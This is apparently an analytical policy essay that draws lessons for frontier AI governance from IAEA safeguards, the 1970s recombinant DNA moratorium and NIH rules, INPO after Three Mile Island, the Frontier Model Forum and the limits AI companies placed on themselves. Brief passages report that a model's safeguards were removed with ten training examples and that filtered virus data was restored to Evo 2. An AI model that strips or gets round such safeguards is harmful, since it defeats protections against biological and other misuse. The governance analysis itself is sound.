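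The discovery in Iraq led to the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors more information and wider access so that they can look for undeclared activities. The protocol is a separate agreement that applies only to countries that accept it. Where it is in force, the agency can eventually conclude that all of a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use, not just the material the country has declared. According to an undated EU statement to the agency's board, the agency had reached this conclusion for 75 countries. By June 2025, 191 countries had some kind of safeguards agreement in force (IAEA, 2025).

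Inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's declarations in the 1990s, but enforcement failed. The agency can report violations to the UN Security Council but cannot stop them. In 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty, which allows members to withdraw if "extraordinary events" threaten their interests. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), who want a similar system for pausing AI development, concede in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that the nuclear one has struggled against determined violators.

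Iran has exposed another weakness, because inspectors there have lost track of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. It contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or ten significant quantities. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and again in the war that began in February 2026, and inspectors have not been back to those sites since the first attacks. In September 2026 the agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

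On 15 November Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out giving the agency access to the sites that had been hit until Iran's conditions were met and the war was definitively over. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports that he said the agency probably wanted to find out how well American weapons had worked. That may be only an excuse, but other governments may now worry, as the Soviets had reason to in 1946, that an enemy could use a list of sites given to inspectors to choose targets.

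### An IAEA for AI

In 2023 several academics and companies, the UN secretary-general and the Pope suggested an IAEA for AI, mostly without saying how it would work. The Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield tried to fill in the details in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). His plan begins with national laws, adds an international agency to monitor them, and then uses access to chips to get countries to take part.

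The national laws would apply to any AI model trained with more than a set amount of compute. Belfield takes 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) as the emerging standard, though the European Union presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" at a tenth of that. At first, companies would only have to notify the government before a large training run. Later they would have to make a written case that the run was safe, as operators of nuclear power stations do, and eventually they might need permission both to train a model and to release it. Regulators would audit the largest data centres and halt runs that broke the rules. A company that refused to cooperate could not buy chips in bulk.

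An International AI Agency would turn these national rules into common standards and check that countries applied them. Like the IAEA, it would also promote the technology and help poorer countries benefit from it. Belfield expected it to grow out of the network of government AI safety institutes and the international AI summits. It could begin by comparing what companies published with what they had promised, then try remote monitoring, and send inspectors into data centres only at the end.

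The third part, a Secure Chips Agreement, copies the NPT's rule on exports. Members would not sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that failed the agency's standards. Belfield thinks this would be a powerful incentive because the chips go out of date within a few years, so countries cannot rely on a stockpile. The chip supply chain is also easier to control than the nuclear one. Each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips each depend on a single company. All of those companies are in the United States or allied countries and territories.

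Belfield acknowledges that the agreement would encourage smuggling, create resentment among countries without chips and add to tension with China. He expects the agency to start with American allies and without China. The nuclear precedent was very different, because the IAEA became effective only after both superpowers backed it. An agency without China could still make allied companies safer, but it could not assure them that their main foreign rivals were following the same rules.

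American policy has also weakened the incentive. Belfield expected export controls to last because both parties supported them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes an August 2025 deal that let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China in exchange for 15 per cent of the revenue. If a country can buy chips, it has less reason to accept inspection to get them. Controls had limits even before the deal. Gomes notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek, working under American restrictions, released a model in January 2025 that it claimed rivalled the leading systems at a fraction of the cost.

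### Three objections

Critics told Belfield's predecessors that governments agreed about the nuclear danger in 1957 and do not agree about AI. Belfield replies that the leading governments already see frontier AI as a possible threat to national security, and that testing new models will provide better evidence. The agency's early history supports his case, because the governments of 1957 disagreed so much about inspection that they could barely approve inspecting a small Japanese reactor. But they all knew what an atomic bomb could do, whereas tests of today's models can show, for example, whether they help people make biological weapons, but cannot settle what a much more capable model would do.

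The second objection is that inspectors can weigh plutonium but not software. Belfield answers that training a frontier model depends heavily on physical equipment. If trends continued, he wrote, the largest training run of 2030 would need tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, which would be hard to hide. This is a good answer for training, but it doesn't cover copies of a finished model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers removed a model's safeguards with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. He wants an international body with some of the IAEA's functions for models whose weights are public, but he would build many of the controls into chips, because compute thresholds miss changes this small.

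A compute threshold also goes out of date faster than the significant quantity. The amount of plutonium in a bomb depends on physics and engineering that have changed slowly, but the compute needed for a given level of AI ability keeps falling as researchers find better methods. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a panel of experts to revise the limit regularly. Each time the limit was lowered, more companies and data centres would come under inspection, so the agency would have more work even if the danger stayed the same.

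Other critics say the IAEA has failed. Belfield replies that most assessments consider it remarkably successful at building agreement on safeguards, promoting nuclear energy and catching violations. Both sides can find support in its record, and they disagree partly about how many failures are acceptable. Other countries have been able to live with a nuclear-armed North Korea because they can deter it. An agency with the IAEA's record would not be good enough if a single hidden AI project could lead to a loss of control, but it would be a great improvement on having no agency if the main danger is a steady stream of smaller harms.

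### Is forty years too long?

Sophia Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most of those that discuss an IAEA for AI also stress its limits, and one common criticism is that AI develops faster than institutions can respond. Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful because it gives researchers a vocabulary for rivalry and deterrence, helps them see what is unlikely to work, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. That is a fair defence of studying nuclear history, but it doesn't show that an agency modelled on the IAEA would succeed.

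The objection about speed is serious. The IAEA took 14 years to get rules for inspecting a country's entire nuclear industry and another 26 to get the Additional Protocol. Belfield accepts that the institutions he proposes could take years or decades, but Al Ramiah and colleagues cite a forecast that AI companies could cross dangerous thresholds as early as 2027 or 2028.

Much of that time passed before governments wanted stronger rules. Once they did, the drafting was fairly quick. The agency had a broader system two years after Soviet policy changed in 1963, and the board approved the full-scope rules a year after the NPT came into force. The Additional Protocol took six years from the discovery in Iraq. Countries took longer to accept new rules, and the agreement between the IAEA and Euratom alone took six years to negotiate and bring into force. An AI agency could save time by borrowing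 from these texts, but it would still need governments that wanted to use them.

The IAEA could also start with weak powers because there was little to inspect. An AI agency founded now would find large data centres already running and several companies training frontier models. If it had to prevent secret projects from the beginning, it would need the power to look for undeclared sites from the beginning too. The IAEA got that power only after its inspectors had missed secret nuclear work in Iraq.

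## The recombinant DNA moratorium and the NIH rules

In July 1974 eleven American scientists asked colleagues worldwide to stop doing two kinds of genetic experiment, though nobody had shown either was dangerous. Researchers complied, and within two years the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US agency that paid for most of the work, had issued detailed safety rules. Unlike the governments that strengthened nuclear inspection after the discovery in Iraq, the biologists acted before anything was known to have gone wrong. By 1982 the NIH had exempted most of the research from its rules.

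### A tumour virus in a gut bacterium

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms in a test tube. One enzyme cuts the DNA and leaves "sticky" ends, and another seals matching ends together. Scientists join a chosen gene to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that copies itself inside bacteria, and put the plasmid into a bacterium. As the bacterium multiplies, it copies the gene and may also make the protein the gene encodes, such as insulin.

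The usual host for recombinant DNA was *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. In the summer of 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a course at Cold Spring Harbor that she planned to put genes into *E. coli* from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in small laboratory animals. Robert Pollack, who ran the course, feared that the bacteria might spread a cancer gene among people and urged Berg to stop. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi 2025) recounts that Berg saw no real danger at first but suspended the work that winter.

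Berg's laboratory had stopped alone, and it lost its lead as a result. Stanley Cohen, who worked down the hall, and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) avoided tumour viruses and used plasmids that carried antibiotic resistance. In March 1973 they got recombinant DNA to copy itself in *E. coli*. John Morrow, another of Berg's students, then joined them, without telling Berg, to clone frog DNA. Cohen and Boyer got the credit and later the patent.

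### The pause

Boyer announced the first result in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids. The method was so simple that some attendees worried about what others would do with it. They voted to send a letter to the National Academy of Sciences, which asked Berg for advice. By the time his committee met in April 1974, scientists were requesting plasmids for the same tumour-virus experiments he had given up, according to Time's *Doomsday*.

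The committee's letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), appeared in *Science* on 26 July. In it, Berg and his ten co-signers asked scientists to put off two types of experiment. The first would put genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance into bacteria that did not already have them. The second would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or similar self-copying DNA. The signers also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early the next year. They acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

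Cohen and Boyer both signed, so the people best able to do the experiments were among those who promised not to do them. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the pause as "universally observed", despite protests from many scientists. The pause lasted seven months and left much of the field free to continue.

The NIH created its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee in October 1974. The following February about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, along with some lawyers and 16 journalists. They agreed, though not unanimously, that most recombinant DNA work should resume with safeguards matched to each experiment's estimated risk. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* still deferred a few kinds of experiment, including those with toxin genes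 or DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

The meeting's most useful idea was to weaken the bacteria. Participants thought that strains bred to die outside the laboratory could make the experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude". Researchers would then have some protection even if someone was careless.

### Matching the experiment to the laboratory

The NIH guidelines of June 1976 were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. Singer (1977) explains in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* that they combined two kinds of barrier. Physical containment ran from P1, ordinary good laboratory practice, to P4, an isolated laboratory of the kind used for the deadliest germs. Biological containment had three levels. EK1 was a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* called K-12, EK2 was a strain altered so that no more than about one bacterium in 100 million would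 survive outside the laboratory, and EK3 was a weakened strain whose safety researchers had also tested in animals.

The table gives the minimum levels for "shotgun" experiments, in which researchers put a random mixture of an organism's DNA into *E. coli*.

| Source of the DNA | Physical level | Biological level |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk bacteria that already exchange genes with *E. coli* | P1 | EK1 |
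| Most plants | P2 | EK1 |
| Birds | P3 | EK2 |
| Primates | P4, or P3 with a safer strain | EK2 with P4, EK3 with P3 |

Work with primate DNA required the strictest containment because this DNA was the most likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. In early 1977 no EK3 strain existed, so this work could go ahead only in the few P4 laboratories. If researchers purified a piece of DNA to 99 per cent and showed that it contained no harmful genes, they could lower one of the two containment levels by a step.

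The guidelines also banned some experiments, including the release of any recombinant organism into the environment. Growing more than ten litres of bacteria that made a harmful product required special permission. A dense culture contains roughly a billion bacteria per millilitre, so ten litres would hold about 10 trillion. If they all escaped, about 100,000 might survive even at the EK2 standard.

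A scientist applying for an NIH grant had to estimate the hazard and describe the precautions. A biohazard committee at the scientist's own institution certified the laboratory, and the NIH panel that judged the science also reviewed the safety plan. The NIH could withhold money from anyone who broke the rules. It planned to send the guidelines to all of its roughly 25,000 grantees and contractors (NIH, 1976).

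This was a strong sanction by the earlier test of whether cheating is worth the risk. A laboratory could lose its funding over an experiment that might put it a few months ahead. Secrecy was also little use, because academic scientists get credit for an experiment by publishing it, and the guidelines called for their papers to describe the containment they used.

The race to clone the insulin gene weakened these incentives. In January 1977 Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher at UCSF, began using a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified, apparently by mistake. His colleagues discovered the breach on 4 February but kept working with the clones and only later destroyed them. The university investigated after rumours spread. An observer in Boyer's laboratory at the time reported that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

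### Companies, Cambridge and Congress

The guidelines bound only scientists with NIH funding. Other federal agencies soon applied them to their own researchers, and most companies chose to comply, according to Johnson (1982) in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*. But no federal rule required companies to comply. Stanford said it would require companies that licensed its gene-cloning patent to follow the guidelines, though Yi finds little evidence that patenting did much to control how people used the technique.

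Boyer's company, Genentech, found a way around the strictest requirements. Cloning the natural human insulin gene required a P4 laboratory, so in 1977 the company hired chemists to build an artificial gene instead. This method also avoided the danger that worried the NIH, because a gene built from scratch could not bring an unknown virus with it.

The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, went further than the federal government. In the summer of 1976, after a hearing on Harvard's plans for a new laboratory, the city council imposed a temporary moratorium on the riskier experiments. The mayor spoke of Frankenstein bugs in the sewers, according to Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI*. A review board of local citizens then spent months drafting rules, and in February 1977 the council passed an ordinance that made the NIH guidelines, with some additions, binding on everyone in the city,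 including companies. The ordinance contradicts the National Library of Medicine's statement that no federal, state or local controls became law in the 1970s, and Johnson records that several state and local governments adopted such measures.

Congress considered proposals ranging from licensing laboratories to banning the research until someone had assessed the risks. Two major bills, S. 1217 in the Senate and H.R. 11192 in the House, got through their committees in 1977 and 1978, but neither reached a floor vote. Cohen was among the scientists who opposed legislation. A narrower bill in 1980, which would have required researchers outside the NIH system to notify the government of their work, also failed.

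A federal law is the most plausible turning point, since it needed votes in Congress but no change in the science or in anyone's view of the danger. It could have given the government authority over private laboratories for the first time. It probably would not have kept the original restrictions in place for long, because by 1978 many scientists considered them excessive. But a regulator with legal powers might have outlasted the fear and been in place to deal with later uses of the technology.

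### Why the rules were relaxed

The guidelines were meant to start strict and change as evidence came in. The NIH loosened them in December 1978 and twice more in 1980. In July 1981 it exempted most work with *E. coli* K-12, the host in about 80 per cent of all studies. Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, and a colleague proposed making the remaining rules voluntary. The advisory committee refused, and in February 1982 voted 17 to 3 for a version that stayed compulsory for institutions with NIH funding.

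Many scientists believe the rules were relaxed because the danger had turned out to be small. *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* reports that by 1982 laboratory work had proved generally safe. A clean record under strict containment does not show that the containment was unnecessary, but the discovery of introns, stretches of DNA that interrupt the genes of higher organisms, also suggested that the danger was small. Because bacteria cannot remove introns, they were much less likely than people had feared to make working animal proteins from natural genes.

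Critics say that scientists had defined the problem so that only they could solve it. At Asilomar, Baltimore ruled out discussion of human genetic engineering and military uses. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and the question of who should control research, but decided against it. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, sees the meeting's legacy as its model of scientific self-regulation rather than any particular rule. Even Roy Curtiss, a leading researcher in the field, warned that the scientists drafting the guidelines might appear to have a vested interest in them.

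Both accounts can be right, because the critics are mostly asking who should have made the decision, a question that remains even though the risk was low. The NIH partly responded to them in December 1978 by adding 14 members to the advisory committee, six of them non-biologists. The largest exemption came after that, which makes it harder to argue that the rules were relaxed only because outsiders had no say.

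### The 2023 pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It said the pause should be verifiable and include all key developers, and that governments should impose one if the developers would not agree. Genetic Literacy Project's *In 1974, genetic engineers called for a moratorium on potentially dangerous technology* (2023) compared the open letter with Berg's.

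The companies did not pause. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that research continued and that current systems are substantially more powerful than the original GPT-4. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. More appeals followed, including a call in October 2025 for a ban on developing superintelligence and the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of 2026.

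Berg's letter came from a small community whose leading members could promise to stop their own experiments, while most signers of the 2023 letter were asking others to stop. Berg's letter also described the experiments precisely enough for scientists to know which ones to avoid, whereas AI developers cannot be sure how powerful a model will be until they have trained it. Finally, the biologists depended on one main funder, the NIH, which could make their promise a condition of funding for much of the field. Frontier AI companies raise their own money, so the closest equivalent to an NIH grant may be access to advanced chips.

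There was also much less money at stake in 1974. Stanford did apply for its patent that November, during the pause, and Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976, but the company's early work on insulin ran on an investment of $100,000. By 1977 commercial competition was straining the rules, which suggests that the biologists acted just in time. The AI companies were competing for far more money by the time anyone asked them to pause.

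The gradual relaxation of the NIH rules is also hard to copy for AI. *E. coli* K-12 was much the same organism in 1981 as in 1976, so after five years of experience the committee knew what to expect from it. Five years of experience with AI models would be less useful for predicting how the next, more capable one would behave.

### Asilomar fifty years later

Scientists returned to Asilomar in February 2025 to mark the anniversary of the 1975 conference. They produced 27 "entreaties" rather than a single joint statement, each endorsed by at least a tenth of the participants, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. One, on AI and biotechnology, suggested "data access levels" modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, with tighter controls for riskier AI models. It also called for better screening of orders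 for synthetic DNA and other biological molecules.

Participants discussed Evo 2, an AI model trained on genetic sequences from a wide range of organisms. Its developers had left out known human viruses to make it harder to misuse. Within a month of its publication, a user had put the virus data back and posted the new version online. By contrast, a weakened bacterium that escaped from a laboratory in the 1970s would almost certainly have died.

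## The nuclear industry's own inspectorate after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. By the end of the year, the American companies that ran nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body that inspects its own members. INPO has no legal powers and, unlike the NIH, no grants to withhold. Even so, every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes Ho Nieh, who chairs the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), calling INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

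### A threat from within

President Jimmy Carter appointed the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, led by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. The commission wanted a new regulatory agency with strict standards, but it doubted that obeying rules would be enough to make a plant safe, so it also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence".

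INPO opened two months later, in December. The utilities had begun planning their response before the commission reported. In *The Electric Industry's Response to Current Events*, Selby was already describing their plans to an audience as the Kemeny report reached the news.

The main study of INPO is Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Rees found that each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself" before the accident. Afterwards they united against "a mutual internal threat, unsafe nuclear utilities". A company could run its own reactors perfectly and still lose its business if another company's carelessness turned the public against nuclear power. In *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling draws on Rees's study to ask whether oil companies could copy INPO.

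The law also gave utilities a financial stake in the safety of one another's plants. Reddy explains in a newsletter on insurance and AI that the Price-Anderson Act requires every operator to help pay for a major accident at any plant once private insurance runs out. If the remaining damage came to $5 billion and were split equally among 100 reactors, operators would owe $50 million per reactor.

The accident made some response likely, but the utilities could easily have chosen a weaker one. For example, they might have put a lobby group in charge of inspecting plants, which the oil spill commission warned the oil industry against doing. That would have been a small change in 1979, and it would probably have produced an inspectorate that few people trusted.

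### Inspection by peers

The oil spill commission described INPO as it worked around 2010, when its members had 104 reactors at 66 sites. INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks studying data from the plant, two weeks on site and up to two more weeks writing its report. It watched operators in simulator exercises and examined how managers ran the plant. INPO avoided checklists, which encourage people to tick boxes.

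INPO posted lessons from mistakes on a private website, without naming the plant, so that other operators could avoid repeating them. It guarded its site ratings more closely. At a conference, usually in November, INPO's president took the chief executives of the 26 utilities into a private room and told them the grade of every site, from 1 (the best) to 5. About 40 per cent of the grades were 1s, and 10 to 15 per cent were 3s or 4s. A chief executive whose site got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulated only the sites that got a 1.

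A poor rating was expensive as well as embarrassing. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the industry's mutual insurer, reviewed the ratings at least once a year and charged better-rated sites less. It also required each utility to belong to INPO or show that it had equivalent oversight. No utility had ever tried the second option, and the commission expected the insurer to consider dropping any that did. In the earlier payoff model, the insurer made defying INPO more expensive without any new law.

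INPO met four times a year with officials from the NRC, which had the power to close plants, and told them about serious problems at particular sites. But the utilities controlled INPO, since their executives sat on its board and approved its budget, which was $99 million in 2010. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, questioned whether INPO could be impartial while the industry paid for it.

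### Peach Bottom

Peach Bottom, a plant that Philadelphia Electric ran in Pennsylvania, was the test of whether the industry would discipline one of its own companies. INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history in a letter to the company's board on 11 January 1988. Austin (1988) forwarded the letter to the NRC on the company's behalf.

INPO's inspectors found clear signs of decline at Peach Bottom in December 1984. A year later they gave the plant the lowest rating, and Pate told the company's chief executive that its standards were "unacceptably low". The rating improved to a 4 after an inspection in October 1986, but many of the old problems remained, and the company's managers were defensive throughout.

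On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because of reports that operators were sleeping on shift. The oil spill commission says INPO's concerns prompted the order. Pate's letter instead credits six General Electric engineers, although he had every reason to claim the credit for INPO. The utility had hired the engineers to make the control-room staff more professional, and they went to the NRC after failing to get its managers to act. The utility's own inquiry later collected accounts of video games, rubber-band fights and everyone in the control room being asleep at once.

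INPO was more effective after the shutdown. At the chief executive's request, it formed a five-member industry panel to advise on the recovery. In August Pate told a committee of the board that the company's recovery plan might well satisfy the NRC, but the changes were unlikely to last because head office had not changed. INPO's inspectors gave the plant the lowest rating again in September. When the company refused to let INPO see the records of its inquiry, Pate insisted until the company gave way.

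In his January letter, Pate called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He noted that operators and the plant manager had lost their posts, while apparently nobody at head office had been held to account. He also asked the company to give copies of the letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Several top executives then lost their jobs, and by August the company had a new chief executive, Joseph Paquette (Commonwealth of Pennsylvania, 1988).

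Peach Bottom kept running for more than a year after INPO first rated it a 5, though the oil spill commission treats it as the case that earned INPO its authority. The commission says a 5 triggers a shutdown, so either that rule came later or nobody applied it. People living nearby could not object to the rating, because INPO kept it secret. If the General Electric engineers had stayed quiet, the plant might have run for even longer, and the case might never have become known as a success for INPO.

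### What the safety figures can show

The industry's record improved. The oil spill commission reports far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns, and "collective radiation accident rates" about a sixth of what they were in the 1980s. That phrase probably refers to workers' total exposure to radiation, which INPO tracks. No site had received a 5, INPO's worst rating, since the late 1980s. Camacho describes a 1998 study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output.

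These figures cannot isolate INPO's effect. Every utility joined, so there are no American non-members to compare them with. INPO already existed in the 1980s, so that decade is a poor baseline. The NRC also changed its own rules and practices in those years, according to its 1989 review of the decade after the accident. Utilities redesigned control rooms and improved training in the same period. Some of those improvements were INPO's work, but utilities also had a commercial reason to make them. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million.

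Peach Bottom is better evidence, because Pate's chronology shows who did what. INPO diagnosed the problem early and helped remove the people responsible, but it needed whistleblowers and a regulator to shut down the reactors.

### Three conditions, applied to AI

INPO depended first on its members' shared reputation. AI companies share a reputation to some extent, since a disaster involving one company's model could lead to strict laws for all of them. But a smaller failure at one company may help its rivals, because many users can switch to another model in minutes. By contrast, most households in 1979 could not choose their electricity supplier. AI companies also have no equivalent of Price-Anderson's shared premiums, though a legislature could create one.

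Even in nuclear power, the sense of shared danger is weaker among newcomers, and most frontier AI developers are newcomers too. Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. An adviser to another said it was "too early" to commit fully. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, thinks newcomers are more likely to see INPO as red tape because they have not seen its benefits.

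The second condition was that members competed little with one another, so they could lend each other inspectors. A Google engineer who spent two weeks inspecting OpenAI could learn a lot that would be useful to Google. The oil spill commission expected the same difficulty among oil companies. It also noted that nuclear plants stay in one place and use few designs. By contrast, a frontier model inspected every two years would be obsolete before its second inspection.

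AI companies came closest to peer inspection in 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. Felstead (2025) points out in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that they tested only models already released to the public. Licensed private verifiers or outside evaluators embedded in the companies could protect secrets better than rivals could, but a chief executive might find their criticism easier to dismiss.

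AI falls furthest short on the third condition, a credible threat of public regulation. The NRC could close Peach Bottom because nuclear plants need its permission to run. American AI companies need no such licence for a frontier model. Electric utilities behaved differently without that threat. After political opposition had blocked regulation of toxic coal ash, they relied on a trade group's voluntary plan, and in 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the ash. The same year, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, ended a voluntary scheme that had left large investment banks to assess their own risks. Its chairman called the scheme "fundamentally flawed".

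The nuclear arrangement could also weaken. Nieh has defended plans to reduce NRC inspections by arguing that the industry's own safety culture is very strong. If the NRC inspects less because INPO is doing well, INPO loses some of the outside pressure that made utilities listen to it.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The nearest thing to INPO in AI is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. It supports independent safety research, and in March 2025 it announced an information-sharing agreement. Members can tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats such as likely attackers, and "capabilities of concern", which the forum's *FMF Information Sharing* defines as abilities that could cause large-scale harm.

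In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum announced in its *Progress Update* that members had shared all of these, including collections of jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards). That is the Forum's own account, and Felstead found few public details of how the sharing works. In a brief published in May, the Forum distinguished information sharing from incident reporting and warned that confusing them could lead to badly designed rules. INPO does both, circulating anonymous lessons among its members and reporting serious problems at named plants to the regulator.

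The Forum has no equivalent of INPO's site inspections, ratings or link to insurance. It has had some success getting rivals to cooperate against outsiders. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies use the Forum to detect attempts by Chinese competitors to copy their models. The utilities Rees describes managed the harder task of uniting against their own worst performers.

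*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws eight lessons from aviation and nuclear power and argues that voluntary bodies can do important safety work in AI. Others want such bodies to have legal backing. A proposal in Lawfare notes that Elon Musk's xAI is outside the Forum, which has no statutory authority, compulsory membership or government oversight. It recommends a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American stockbrokers govern themselves under the SEC's supervision.

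Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body on 14 July 2026. Three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan based on FINRA, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy. Compulsory membership would solve the problem of companies refusing to join, but not the problem of secrets. An industry-funded body would also face the same doubts about its independence as INPO.

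### The antitrust problem

American antitrust law makes cooperation between competitors risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they condemn some kinds outright, including most agreements to restrict output. Felstead considers four versions of a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023, in which developers pause work when a model fails tests for dangerous abilities.

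| How the pause comes about | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, with no agreement | Little |
| Companies sign a contract with each other to pause | Considerable, because a court may see it as an agreement to restrict output |
| Each company signs with the same auditor and pauses if anyone's model fails | Uncertain, though objective tests by an independent auditor would help |
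| A law requires the pause | None |

INPO's history suggests one way round the problem. The utilities inspected and graded each other, but it was the NRC that ordered Peach Bottom to close. AI companies could likewise inspect and grade each other and leave shutdown orders to a government regulator. They would still need rules to prevent them from exchanging prices or product plans through inspections and incident reports, but they would not have to agree with each other to produce less.

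Companies also want clearer antitrust guidance, which Anthropic asked for in 2024. That December, the federal antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and they did not seek comments on new ones until February 2026 (Competitive Enterprise Institute, 2026). New guidelines would help, but states and private parties can also sue, and private parties bring most antitrust cases.

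Felstead therefore also discusses safe harbours that Congress could write into law, modelled on existing protections for joint research. A law that protected any pause companies described as a safety measure could let them slow their competition or shut out newcomers. A narrower law could protect inspections and incident reports and give a regulator the power to order pauses, but Congress would also have to create that regulator.

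## Limits that AI companies placed on themselves

A company that pauses its work without an agreement with competitors runs little antitrust risk. OpenAI and Anthropic both created arrangements meant to make such a pause possible. OpenAI put a nonprofit board in charge of its business, capped its investors' profits and promised to help a safer rival that was close to AGI. Anthropic let outside trustees choose some of its directors and published a policy on when it would stop. By the spring of 2026, OpenAI's board had dismissed its chief executive and taken him back within five days, and Anthropic had withdrawn its pledge to pause.

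### How OpenAI meant to restrain itself

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it added a commercial arm because donations could not pay for the compute it wanted. The nonprofit's board controlled this business, and investors had no vote on who sat on the board. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would receive anything above that. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* says the company capped returns because it might otherwise chase unlimited profits and release something catastrophically dangerous.

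In the earlier payoff model, the cap limited G, the prize for racing ahead. But the cap was 100 times the investment, so $1 billion could still earn $100 billion, and investors had plenty of reason to want speed long before the cap affected them.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

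OpenAI would judge whether a rival was safety-conscious and how likely it was to succeed. Suppose it gave a rival a 55 per cent chance of succeeding within two years and itself a 60 per cent chance. The rival would pass the suggested trigger without being ahead, and the charter doesn't specify what OpenAI should do then. The rival would also have to want the help, and nobody outside OpenAI had a clear way to enforce the promise.

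### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. They were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. In a statement, they accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with the board, but they gave no examples.

No investor had the legal power to overrule them. Microsoft, the largest, learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. By Monday it had offered jobs to Altman, to OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, who had resigned in protest, and to any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to go. According to press reports at the time, the board also asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about a merger, and he declined. Late on 21 November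 the directors agreed to take Altman back, and everyone who had voted against him except D'Angelo left the board.

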